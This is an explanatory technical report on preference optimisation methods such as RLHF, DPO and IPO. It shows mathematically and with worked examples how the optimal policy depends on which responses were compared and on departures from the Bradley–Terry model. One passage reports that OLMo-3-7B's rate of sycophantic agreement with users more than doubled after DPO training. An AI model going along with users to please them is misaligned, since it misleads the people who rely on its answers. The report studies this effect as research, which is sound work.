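# Why preference-optimised policies depend on their training task, and how robust alignment objectives try to remove the dependence

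## Preference optimisation and what can shift after training

Preference optimisation is a family of methods for training language models on comparisons. A person, or often another model, picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. Training then makes responses like the preferred one more probable and responses like the other less probable. This happens after pretraining on a very large body of text and usually after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers to instructions. Even after fine-tuning, a model can give unhelpful, dishonest or unsafe answers, as Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*.

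The two best-known methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO). Both are in ordinary use. *WildTrace* (2026) lists supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and DPO as the usual parts of post-training, and *Represented but misread* (2026) follows two recent open models, OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5, through their DPO stages.

Preference comparisons depend on who chose the prompts, which model wrote the responses and who judged them. The developer then releases the trained model to users who ask about other things. How well the model handles those requests is partly an empirical question, but there is also a theoretical claim that the standard objectives make even the best possible policy depend on where the data came from. If so, more data of the same kind and a perfect optimiser would not remove the dependence.

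### Policies, rewards and divergence

A prompt $x$ is the model's input text and a response $y$ is its output text. A policy $\pi$ is the model viewed as a probability distribution, where $\pi(y|x)$ is the probability of response $y$ given prompt $x$. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before preference training, usually after supervised fine-tuning. A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, the winner $y_w$ and the loser $y_l$.

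A reward model is a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, $r(x,y)$, meant to measure how good the response is. The data contain choices and no numbers, so something has to connect the two. The usual link is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$ is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. If the two rewards are equal, this probability is 50%, and if $y_1$'s reward is higher by about 2.2, it is 90%. Developers fit the reward model by finding the rewards that make the raters' recorded choices most probable.

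The Bradley–Terry model depends only on differences in reward, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the predicted preferences. The model is also quite restrictive. If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, the model requires A to beat C about 98.8% of the time. Real raters may not follow this pattern, and may even prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no assignment of rewards can reproduce.

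The last ingredient is a measure of how far training has moved the policy. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ at a prompt is

$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y|x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}.$$

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference policy gives each of them 50%, and the trained policy gives A 90% and B 10%. The divergence is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.5)$, which is about $0.53 - 0.16 = 0.37$. It is zero only when the two policies agree. It is not symmetric, so swapping the policies in this example gives a different value, 0.51. It is infinite if the trained policy gives positive probability to a response that has zero probability under the reference policy.

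### The RLHF objective and its solution

RLHF looks for the policy with the highest expected reward, minus a charge for moving away from the reference policy:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\big[\text{KL}(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x))\big].$$

The symbol $\rho$ stands for the distribution of prompts, and $\beta > 0$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for this penalty. It preserves some variety in the responses, and it keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate. The second reason implies that a reward model is reliable only close to its training data.

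In the earlier two-response example, let A's reward be $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ and B's reward be 0, so that raters pick A nine times out of ten, and let $\beta = 1$.

| Probability of A | Expected reward | KL divergence | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.10 | 0 | 1.10 |
| 90% | 1.98 | 0.37 | 1.61 |
| 99% | 2.18 | 0.64 | 1.54 |
| 100% | 2.20 | 0.69 | 1.50 |

The optimum is 90%, even though A is the better response and always choosing it would earn more reward. In general the optimum has a closed form:

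$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

The formula multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. In the example, the weights of A and B are 9 to 1. Halving $\beta$ makes them 81 to 1, and doubling it makes them 3 to 1.

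The proof is short, and Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, write it out in full. Divide the objective at a single prompt by $\beta$ and move the reward inside the logarithm. What remains is

$$\sum_y \pi(y|x)\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{\pi(y|x)} \;=\; -\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \log Z(x).$$

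The term $\log Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best choice is $\pi = \pi^*$. In the example, $\log Z$ is $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$, the top value in the table.

### DPO and IPO

The closed form is hard to use directly because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response. RLHF avoids computing this sum by sampling responses from the current policy, scoring them and adjusting the policy a little at a time. This takes substantial computing resources. Wang and colleagues note that the standard version must hold four models in memory at once.

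Rafailov and colleagues found a shortcut, which was to solve the closed form for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The troublesome $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt. Since the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, $Z(x)$ cancels. That leaves a loss written entirely in terms of the policy:

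$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right].$$

Training lowers this loss by raising the winner's probability relative to the loser's, with both measured against the reference policy. It uses no separate reward model and no sampling. The quantity $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ replaces the reward model's score, so the literature calls it an implicit reward. If the Bradley–Terry model holds and the fit is exact, DPO and RLHF have the same optimum.

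Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO) to address pairs in which one response always wins. For these pairs, a Bradley–Terry fit needs an infinite gap in reward, and DPO drives the losing response's probability to zero whatever the value of $\beta$. IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with the squared error $\big(h - \tfrac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2$, where $h$ is the difference of log-ratios inside the DPO loss without its factor $\beta$. This pulls $h$ towards the finite value $\tfrac{1}{2\beta}$.

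### Three distributions behind one dataset

With unlimited data, the DPO loss becomes an average over three sources of randomness:

1. The prompt distribution $\rho$, from which the prompts come.
2. The behaviour policy $\mu$, from which the two competing responses come.
3. The human judgements $p(y \succ y'|x)$, which decide the winner. This is a probability because raters disagree, and it is already an average over whichever people the developer asked.

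In the textbook recipe, $\mu$ is the reference policy, so the developer samples two responses from the fine-tuned model and asks people to choose between them. Developers do not always follow this recipe. For OLMo 3, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), 125,000 of the preference pairs take the winning response from Qwen3-32B and the losing one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, both made by another developer. These pairs were not judged individually. In place of $p$, the developer used the rule that the larger model writes the better answer. GPT-4.1 judged a further set of pairs, drawn from a pool of 23 open models.

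This differs from drawing two responses independently from a single $\mu$ and having a human compare them, so the theory applies only loosely. The choice of pairs still seems to matter. *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' own report, describes different gains from the two sets. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that OLMo-3-7B's rate of sycophantic agreement (going along with the user) more than doubled after DPO, and that training on the GPT-judged pairs alone gave a lower rate than training on the large-versus-small pairs alone. The two sets differ in both responses and judge, so the comparison cannot show which difference was responsible.

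Each of the three distributions can change between training and use.

A prompt shift is a change in $\rho$. The usual example is summarisation, where the training prompts are informal Reddit posts and the later prompts are news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) uses this case and a milder shift from questions for engineers to questions about cooking.

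A response shift is a change in the responses being compared while the prompts stay the same. It happens whenever a developer reuses old comparisons for a new model that writes differently. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) deliberately created one in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They kept the validation prompts of a public dataset, generated new answers with two versions of Llama-3-8B, and used GPT-4 to label the new pairs.

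The choice of $\mu$ also limits what anyone can learn from the data. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model that supplies the candidates almost never writes the religious reply, the dataset will hold no comparison that could reveal this difference. When the researchers sampled four responses at a time from each of 21 models, 60 to 80% of the sets contained nothing that leaned towards the more traditional or security-minded values in their scheme.

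A preference shift is a change in $p$, so that raters judge the same two responses to the same prompt differently. A reply recommending a face mask on a crowded train might have seemed odd to many raters in 2018 and sensible in 2020. In *Right Now, Wrong Then*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024) list new information, changes in who answers the survey and social influence among the causes. They let the Bradley–Terry reward depend on time, $r(x,y,t)$, because a method that ignores dates treats outdated judgements as noise and gives them the same weight as recent ones. Preferences also differ between people at the same time. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found wide disagreement within every country about which response was best, so hiring different raters can be enough to change $p$.

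Real changes of domain tend to mix these kinds of shift. Moving from Reddit posts to news articles changes the prompts, and it may also change what people want from a summary. Lin and colleagues partly controlled for the change in preferences by using Reddit and news summaries judged by the same labellers. Most comparisons between public datasets have no such control.

### Two meanings of "task-dependent"

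Choi, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improving Robust Preference Optimization*, criticise existing methods because their optimal solutions depend heavily on the training task. They use "task" mainly to mean the distribution that generated the compared responses, $\mu$, rather than the kind of prompt, such as summarising Reddit posts or answering questions about engineering.

These are different complaints, and much of the confusion in this area comes from running them together. Dependence on $\mu$ is a matter of two training runs. Keep the prompts and the raters, swap in responses from another model, train again, and see whether the resulting policy is the same. The everyday worry about $\rho$ concerns a single training run whose policy then meets unfamiliar prompts. A method could pass the first test perfectly and still summarise news badly, because agreement between two policies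 on Reddit posts implies nothing about the quality of either on news. (There is a stricter version of the $\rho$ question, which again compares two runs: would training on a different mix of prompts change what the policy does on the prompts that both mixes contain?)

The literature does not always distinguish shifts in $\mu$ from shifts in $\rho$. Choi and colleagues state their mathematical result for $\mu$, but their main out-of-distribution experiment trains on Reddit posts and tests on news articles, which is primarily a change in $\rho$. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) trains for the worst case over shifts in the mix of user groups, the prompts and the labels. It holds $\mu$, the distribution of response pairs, fixed because an offline dataset fixes it. Both methods can therefore be described as robust out of distribution, although only the first has a guarantee about $\mu$.

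The complaint about $\mu$ is puzzling because the closed form for $\pi^*$ contains neither the prompt distribution $\rho$ nor the behaviour policy $\mu$. The prompt distribution drops out because the optimum is calculated separately for each prompt, so making a prompt more common does not change the best answer to it. The behaviour policy is absent because the objective averages over responses from $\pi itself$. If the optimum depends on which responses people compared, that dependence must therefore come through $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, $r$ or $\beta$. It can come through $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, because Rafailov and colleagues fit a substitute reference policy to the winning responses in the dataset when the original fine-tuned model is unavailable. More often, the likely source is $r$, which the formula takes as given but which must be estimated from the comparisons.

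## How the optimal policy depends on which responses were compared

Azar and colleagues wrote down a more general objective than that of RLHF. It does without a reward and uses the preference probabilities directly:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot|x),\; y'\sim\mu(\cdot|x)}\Big[\Psi\big(p(y \succ y'|x)\big)\Big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\big[\text{KL}(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x))\big].$$

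The policy produces a response $y$, and the behaviour policy $\mu$ produces a response $y'$ to compare it with. The payoff is a non-decreasing function $\Psi$ of the probability that raters prefer $y$ to $y'$. Azar and colleagues call this family of objectives Ψ-preference optimisation, or ΨPO.

Now fix a prompt and a response, and average the payoff over opponents:

$$g(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu(\cdot|x)}\Big[\Psi\big(p(y \succ y'|x)\big)\Big].$$

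This is one number per response, so it can take the place of the reward $r$ in the proof for RLHF, and every step of that proof still works. The optimum is

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(g(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}.$$

The prompt distribution is still absent, but $\mu$ now sits inside $g$.

For IPO, $\Psi(q)=q$, so $g$ is the win rate against the behaviour policy $\mu$, which is the average probability that raters prefer $y$ to a response from $\mu$. Suppose raters always prefer A to B, and $\mu$ produces each of them half the time. A always beats B and ties with itself, so its win rate is 75%, and B's is 25%. With a uniform reference policy, IPO gives A a probability of $\sigma(0.5/\beta)$, which is 62% at $\beta = 1$ and 99% at $\beta = 0.1$.

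Changing $\mu$ can change the optimal policy only if there are at least three responses. With two, the policy depends only on the gap between their win rates, which $\mu$ does not affect. If $\mu$ produced A 90% of the time, for example, the win rates would fall to 55% and 5%, but the gap would still be 50 points.

IPO ends up with win rates, even though each of its training examples is a single pair with a single winner, because the quantity $h$ in its loss is always a score for $y$ minus a score for $y'$. A full table of pairwise preferences usually doesn't fit that form, so minimising the squared error gives the closest fit, which scores each response by its average result. Frequent opponents count for more in that average. Azar and colleagues prove this for pairs whose two responses are independent draws from $\mu$.

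### When the behaviour policy cancels

Choi and colleagues treat DPO as another member of the family, in which $\Psi$ is the logit, $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, the inverse of the logistic function. They conclude that the solutions of DPO and IPO both depend strongly on $\mu$.

For IPO this is right. For DPO there is a catch, because under the Bradley–Terry model the logit of a preference probability is just a difference of rewards. Leaving out the prompt,

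$$\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}\big[\text{logit}\; p(y \succ y')\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}\big[r(y) - r(y')\big] = r(y) - \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}\big[r(y')\big].$$

The last term, the average reward of the behaviour policy's responses, is the same for every $y$, so the normalising constant $Z$ absorbs it. This leaves the usual RLHF solution, which does not contain $\mu$.

Azar and colleagues used this cancellation to show that DPO belongs to the family, and they state the logit formula for DPO only under the Bradley–Terry assumption. The formula therefore cannot support Choi and colleagues' argument, because $\mu$ drops out under that assumption and nobody has shown that the formula describes DPO without it. Their conclusion could still be true, but DPO can depend on $\mu$ only when preferences violate Bradley–Terry, and finding that dependence requires working out what DPO does with such preferences.

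Even when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, IPO's optimal policy depends on which responses were compared. Suppose three responses A, B and C have rewards $\ln 99$, $\ln 9$ and $0$. Then A beats C 99% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, and A beats B about 92% of the time. If the behaviour policy almost always produces C, the win rates of A and B differ by about 9 percentage points. If it almost always produces B, they differ by about 42. With a uniform reference policy and $\beta = 0.1$, IPO makes A about 2.5 times as likely as B in the first case and about 65 times as likely in the second. DPO's optimal policy is the same in both cases. Changing the behaviour policy cannot reverse the order of the two win rates under IPO, because under Bradley–Terry a response with a higher reward does better against every opponent.

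IPO has its own condition for independence from $\mu$, which is that the margins by which preference probabilities exceed 50% add up. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, then A has to beat C 70% of the time. Bradley–Terry would require 69%, so the two conditions are nearly the same for mild preferences. They differ more for strong preferences. If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, IPO's condition would require A to beat C 130% of the time, which is impossible.

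### A three-response example

Choi and colleagues illustrate their claim with three responses and no prompt. The table gives the probability that the response in each row beats the response in each column.

| | $y_0$ | $y_1$ | $y_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y_0$ | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| $y_1$ | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| $y_2$ | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Raters usually prefer $y_2$ to $y_0$, $y_0$ to $y_1$, and $y_2$ to $y_1$, so their preferences give a consistent order with $y_2$ first. But the strengths of the preferences do not fit Bradley–Terry. The logits of 0.70 and 0.99 are 0.85 and 4.60. Under Bradley–Terry, the logit for $y_2$ against $y_1$ would be their sum, 5.44, so $y_2$ would win 99.6% of the time. It actually wins 75% of the time, which is a logit of 1.10.

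This can easily happen with real responses. Suppose $y_1$ is the same answer as $y_0$ but with an obvious error. Nearly everyone would choose $y_0$ over $y_1$. The third response, $y_2$, might take a different approach that most people like better, but that a quarter of people dislike so much that they would choose $y_1$ over it, despite the error.

The experiment used a uniform reference policy, $\beta = 1$, and 10,000 pairs from each of two behaviour policies. One behaviour policy was uniform, and the other produced $y_1$ 70% of the time and each of the other responses 15% of the time. Choi and colleagues report that DPO and IPO both favoured $y_2$ with the uniform data and $y_0$ with the skewed data, while their own method favoured $y_2$ with both. They present the results as a chart. The probabilities below were calculated for this report from their matrix, assuming unlimited data.

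To get the IPO policy, we exponentiate the win rates and rescale the results. With uniform opponents, the win rate of $y_0$ is $(0.50 + 0.99 + 0.30)/3 \approx 0.597$. With skewed opponents, it is $0.15 \times 0.50 + 0.70 \times 0.99 + 0.15 \times 0.30 = 0.813$.

| | Win rate, uniform $\mu$ | IPO policy | Win rate, skewed $\mu$ | IPO policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y_0$ | 0.597 | 0.36 | 0.813 | 0.39 |
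| $y_1$ | 0.253 | 0.26 | 0.389 | 0.26 |
| $y_2$ | 0.650 | 0.38 | 0.705 | 0.35 |

As $y_1$ makes up more of the data, the top-ranked response changes from $y_2$ to $y_0$, even though the raters' preferences stay the same. Both $y_0$ and $y_2$ beat $y_1$, but $y_0$ beats it by more, so it gains more from the extra comparisons. Similarly, if chess players are ranked by their percentage of wins and mostly play beginners, the player who beats beginners most often ranks above someone who would usually beat that player. If $y_0$ and $y_2$ share the remainder equally, the switch happens when $y_1$ makes up about 45% of the behaviour policy's output.

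At $\beta = 1$ the probabilities move by only three percentage points, because win rates lie between 0 and 1 and can barely move the policy away from the reference at this value of $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, switching from the uniform to the skewed data changes the IPO policy from (0.37, 0.01, 0.62) to (0.74, 0.01, 0.25). At $\beta = 0.01$, the value that Choi and colleagues use for IPO with real language models, the policy in this toy problem would choose $y_2$ more than 99% of the time after training on the uniform data, and $y_0$ more than 99% of the time after training on the skewed data.

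### What DPO converges to

For the same example, the logit formula gives average logits of 1.25, −1.90 and 0.65 under the uniform behaviour policy. The resulting policy would be (0.63, 0.03, 0.34), which favours $y_0$, but in the experiment DPO favoured $y_2$ on the uniform data. The formula goes wrong because one lopsided comparison, 99% with a logit of 4.60, dominates the average.

To find the real minimiser, start from the Bradley–Terry fit. Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum whether or not the preferences follow Bradley–Terry, as long as the best fit is finite. So it is enough to find the rewards that make the raters' choices most probable and put them into the RLHF solution. With unlimited data, these rewards maximise

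$$\sum_{y,y'} \mu(y)\,\mu(y')\; p(y \succ y')\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big).$$

Consider what happens when the reward of one response $z$ goes up slightly. The log-probability of each comparison that $z$ won goes up at the rate $1-\sigma(r(z)-r(y'))$, and the log-probability of each comparison that $z$ lost goes down at the rate $\sigma(r(z)-r(y'))$. Since $z$ wins with probability $p(z \succ y')$, the two effects combine to $p(z \succ y') - \sigma(r(z)-r(y'))$. At the maximum, the average over opponents has to be zero:

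$$\sum_{y'}\mu(y')\,p(z \succ y') \;=\; \sum_{y'}\mu(y')\,\sigma\big(r(z)-r(y')\big) \quad\text{for every } z \text{ that } \mu \text{ can produce}.$$

The left side is the true win rate of $z$ against $\mu$, and the right side is the win rate that the fitted rewards imply. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives this result with the same proof. The fit matches each response's overall win rate against $\mu$, but it may not match the win rates between individual responses.

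Solving these equations numerically gives the following policies, with probabilities in the order $y_0$, $y_1$, $y_2$.

| | Uniform $\mu$ | Skewed $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, true minimiser | (0.40, 0.07, 0.53) | (0.63, 0.06, 0.31) |
| Logit formula | (0.63, 0.03, 0.34) | (0.88, 0.02, 0.10) |
| IPO | (0.36, 0.26, 0.38) | (0.39, 0.26, 0.35) |

DPO's policy therefore does depend on $\mu$ here, and at this value of $\beta$ it changes much more than IPO's. The favoured responses also match the experiment. Choi and colleagues were right about the effect, but their formula is incorrect.

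The fitted probabilities for each pair show where the distortion comes from.

| | Raters | Fit, uniform $\mu$ | Fit, skewed $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y_0$ beats $y_1$ | 99% | 86% | 91% |
| $y_2$ beats $y_1$ | 75% | 88% | 83% |
| $y_2$ beats $y_0$ | 70% | 57% | 33% |

With uniform data, the fit is wrong by 13 or 14 percentage points on every pair. With skewed data, the error falls to 8 points on the two common pairs and rises to 37 on the rare pair, $y_2$ against $y_0$, which makes up only about 450 of the 10,000 comparisons (4.5%). Those 450 are enough to estimate quite precisely that raters prefer $y_2$ to $y_0$ about 70% of the time. The fit still predicts 33%, because the other comparisons imply the opposite preference and a single reward per response cannot match all the observed preference rates.

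Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove the general version. Up to a constant, the Bradley–Terry loss is the average KL divergence between the raters' true preference and the fitted one, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. The weights determine which pairs the fit gets wrong, unless some rewards reproduce every preference, in which case all the divergences can be zero and the weights don't matter. This version also covers datasets whose pairs are not two independent draws from one policy.

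### Borda voting

Under the fitted model, a response with a higher reward has a higher win rate against any fixed mix of opponents. The matching condition makes the fitted win rates against $\mu$ equal the true ones, so the learned reward must rank responses by their true win rates against $\mu$.

In a Borda count, each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate earns one point for every rival ranked below it. Ranking candidates by their total points is equivalent to ranking them by how often they beat a randomly chosen rival. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that Bradley–Terry learning ranks responses by Borda count when every pair is equally likely to appear. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) states the result for a general distribution of candidates, where a response's Borda score is its win rate against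 a random draw from that distribution.

In the voting analogy, the example's skewed behaviour policy $\mu$ corresponds to an election with 20 candidates: three copies of $y_0$, fourteen of $y_1$ and three of $y_2$. Under Borda's rule, adding a dozen copies of an unpopular third candidate can change whether $y_0$ or $y_2$ wins, which seems unfair. A developer who reuses comparisons from a weak model may accidentally do something similar, because weak models produce many bad responses for the better ones to beat.

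The Borda result also means that exact DPO and exact IPO favour the same response whenever the reference policy is uniform, since both rank responses by win rate against $\mu$. This is hard to reconcile with a four-response example in which Azar and colleagues report that DPO favours $y_1$, which beats one rival 99% of the time, while IPO favours $y_4$, which loses to none. If all pairs appeared equally often, $y_4$ would have an average win rate of 69% and $y_1$ one of 50%, so the exact minimiser of the DPO loss would also favour $y_4$. The reported difference must therefore come from something else, such as uneven sampling, a small sample or incomplete optimisation.

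The fitted ranking is guaranteed to follow win rates only if every response is compared with the same mix of opponents. If good responses are mostly compared with other good responses and bad ones with other bad ones, the fit still matches each response's win rate against its actual opponents, but these win rates are no longer comparable. Real datasets often have this structure, since developers choose pairs in many ways.

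### Reward models and preference models

Munos and colleagues point out that a reward model's score is meaningful only as a comparison with other responses. Since the model isn't given another response to compare against, the comparison is implicitly with the responses in its training data. A preference model instead takes two responses as input and estimates the probability that a person prefers one to the other.

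Training a preference model is ordinary classification. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the best prediction for each pair is the true probability $p(y \succ y'|x)$. How often a pair appears doesn't matter as long as it appears at all, because the prediction for one pair does not have to be consistent with the prediction for any other. In the example, a preference model would learn all three probabilities (99%, 75% and 70%) from either dataset.

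For reward models, Munos and colleagues also prove a converse. If the best Bradley–Terry fit under some $\mu$ is wrong about even one pair, then another behaviour policy, covering the same responses, leads to different rewards. When the fit is wrong about how often $y$ beats $y'$, one such policy halves the frequency of every response except $y'$ and gives the freed probability to $y'$. This gives comparisons with $y'$ more weight in both the true and the fitted win rates of $y$. Those rates matched under $\mu$, but they now differ because the fit is wrong about this pair, so the old rewards are no longer optimal. Together with the cancellation, this shows that when data are unlimited and $\mu$ covers every response, the optimum of DPO and RLHF is independent of $\mu$ if and only if the preferences follow Bradley–Terry exactly.

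This matters to developers who train in several rounds, collecting new comparisons from the latest model each time. Munos and colleagues argue that these developers would have to relearn a reward model from scratch as the responses change, but could keep a preference model and add to it. They acknowledge that this argument assumes an ideal case, and that with limited data a preference model will also be more accurate on the kinds of pairs it has seen most. They still expect it to be much less sensitive to the training distribution than a reward model, but their summarisation experiments do not test this, and they warn that those experiments are not a fair comparison of the two approaches.

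Using a preference model doesn't fully remove the dependence either, because the policy still needs an objective. If that objective is the win rate against $\mu$, as in IPO, the optimal policy again depends on $\mu$.

### Why mixed tastes break Bradley–Terry

So it matters a lot whether real preferences follow Bradley–Terry. We have strong reason to expect that they don't, even if each person's preferences do.

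Suppose half of all raters have no preference among A, B and C and choose at random, which fits a Bradley–Terry model with three equal rewards. The other half also follow Bradley–Terry, but they prefer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 90% of the time, and therefore A to C 98.8% of the time. In the pooled data, A beats B and B beats C, each 70% of the time. For one Bradley–Terry model to fit the pooled data, A would have to beat C about 84% of the time, but it does so only 74% of the time.

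The cause is the curvature of the logistic function. Pooling averages probabilities, while Bradley–Terry requires the logits to add up, and an average of several logistic curves is generally not logistic. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes a single reward model fitted to such a mixture as the utility function of a "mythical" user. It also bounds how much average satisfaction real users can lose when a developer optimises for that user.

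Larger differences between people can produce cycles. Munos and colleagues give an example with three raters, each of whom has a perfectly consistent ranking:

| Rater | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $y_3$ | $y_1$ | $y_2$ |
| 2 | $y_2$ | $y_3$ | $y_1$ |
| 3 | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |

Two of the three raters prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, two prefer $y_2$ to $y_3$, and two prefer $y_3$ to $y_1$. With uniform comparisons, every response has a win rate of 50%, so all the rewards are equal. If the behaviour policy produces $y_2$ half the time and the others a quarter of the time each, the win rates of $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ become 54%, 50% and 46%, and $y_1$ is the favourite. Oversampling $y_3$ would make $y_2$ the favourite, and oversampling $y_1$ would make $y_3$ the favourite, so the choice of behaviour policy can determine the favourite even when the raters' preferences stay the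 same.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, including who the rater is, what instructions they had, and random errors of judgement. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, for example, combines comparisons in which raters chose the more helpful response with comparisons in which they chose the less harmful one. The input to a reward model trained on both sets doesn't include which criterion raters used, so the model has to merge the two criteria. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a model that predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single score, and used it to detect where the criteria conflict.

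The paper's other example shows how pooling preferences can hurt a minority. An assistant helps high-school students apply to college, and the developer asks users whether they want to see information about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. Most users come from wealthier families and slightly prefer to see something else. The trained assistant then mentions the grants less, because Borda's rule scores a response by how often people prefer it, regardless of how much it matters to them. This helps the majority a little and hurts low-income students a lot.

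Small departures from Bradley–Terry cause small changes in the rewards, and larger departures cause larger ones, but none of this measures how far typical preference data depart from it. The departure in the three-response example is large, 75% where Bradley–Terry would require 99.6%, and Choi and colleagues evidently designed the example to make the effect visible. Still, given how much people disagreed in the survey by Zhang and colleagues, it would be surprising if typical data fit Bradley–Terry exactly.

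### Data that fit Bradley–Terry by construction

Some preference data follow Bradley–Terry exactly, for a reason that is not very reassuring. Pukdee and colleagues show that this happens whenever the winning responses all come from one source and the losing responses independently from another. If $p_+$ is the distribution of winners and $p_-$ the distribution of losers, the fitted reward is

$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{p_+(y|x)}{p_-(y|x)}.$$

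The large-versus-small pairs for OLMo 3 closely resemble this recipe. If we ignore any filtering of the pairs, a response that the large model is ten times as likely to generate as the small one gets a reward of $\ln 10$, whether or not people would like it. Putting this reward into the closed form gives the DPO optimum, $\pi^* \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,(p_+/p_-)^{1/\beta}$.

The optimum here depends entirely on which models wrote the responses, even though Bradley–Terry holds. This is consistent with the cancellation, which keeps the preferences $p$ fixed and changes only how often each response appears. When the winner is decided by which model wrote each response, changing the models changes $p$. Independence from $\mu$ is useful only if the labels reflect a judgement that would be the same whoever wrote the responses.

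### Missing and rare responses

The cancellation also requires $\mu$ to give nonzero probability to every response that the policy might produce. Azar and colleagues give an example with three responses, in which $\mu$ produces $y_1$ and $y_2$ half the time each and never produces $y_3$. The IPO loss then determines only the ratio of $\pi(y_1)$ to $\pi(y_2)$. If raters always prefer $y_1$ and $\beta = 1$, the policies (0.56, 0.34, 0.10) and (0.06, 0.04, 0.90) both minimise the loss. The DPO loss also leaves the probability of $y_3$ undetermined, because it too depends only on the relative probabilities of responses that were compared. In practice, the probability of $y_3$ depends on where training starts and how the network generalises.

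A language model that samples from its full distribution gives every possible text some probability, but a finite dataset contains only a tiny fraction of the possible responses. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (Nath, Jung and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset in which most comparisons are between $y_1$ and $y_2$ and few involve $y_3$. The fit may be accurate for the two common responses and badly wrong for $y_3$, even if people like $y_3$ as much as $y_2$.

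Nath and colleagues connect this to pairs on which raters are evenly split, which they say Bradley–Terry models cannot capture perfectly. A Bradley–Terry model can reproduce an even split exactly by giving both responses the same reward, but those rewards may be hard to estimate. When a response appears in only a few comparisons and the labels are close to coin flips, chance has a large effect on its estimated reward. This problem may be common, since Nath and colleagues found that the two responses had equal scores in about 17% of the pairs in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. More data would fix it, whereas the 37-point error in the three-response example would remain however many pairs the developer collected.

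Even the guarantee for exact Bradley–Terry preferences assumes that the model can give each response whatever reward fits best. A real network has limited capacity and shares its parameters across prompts, so the optimal policy can also depend on the mix of prompts.

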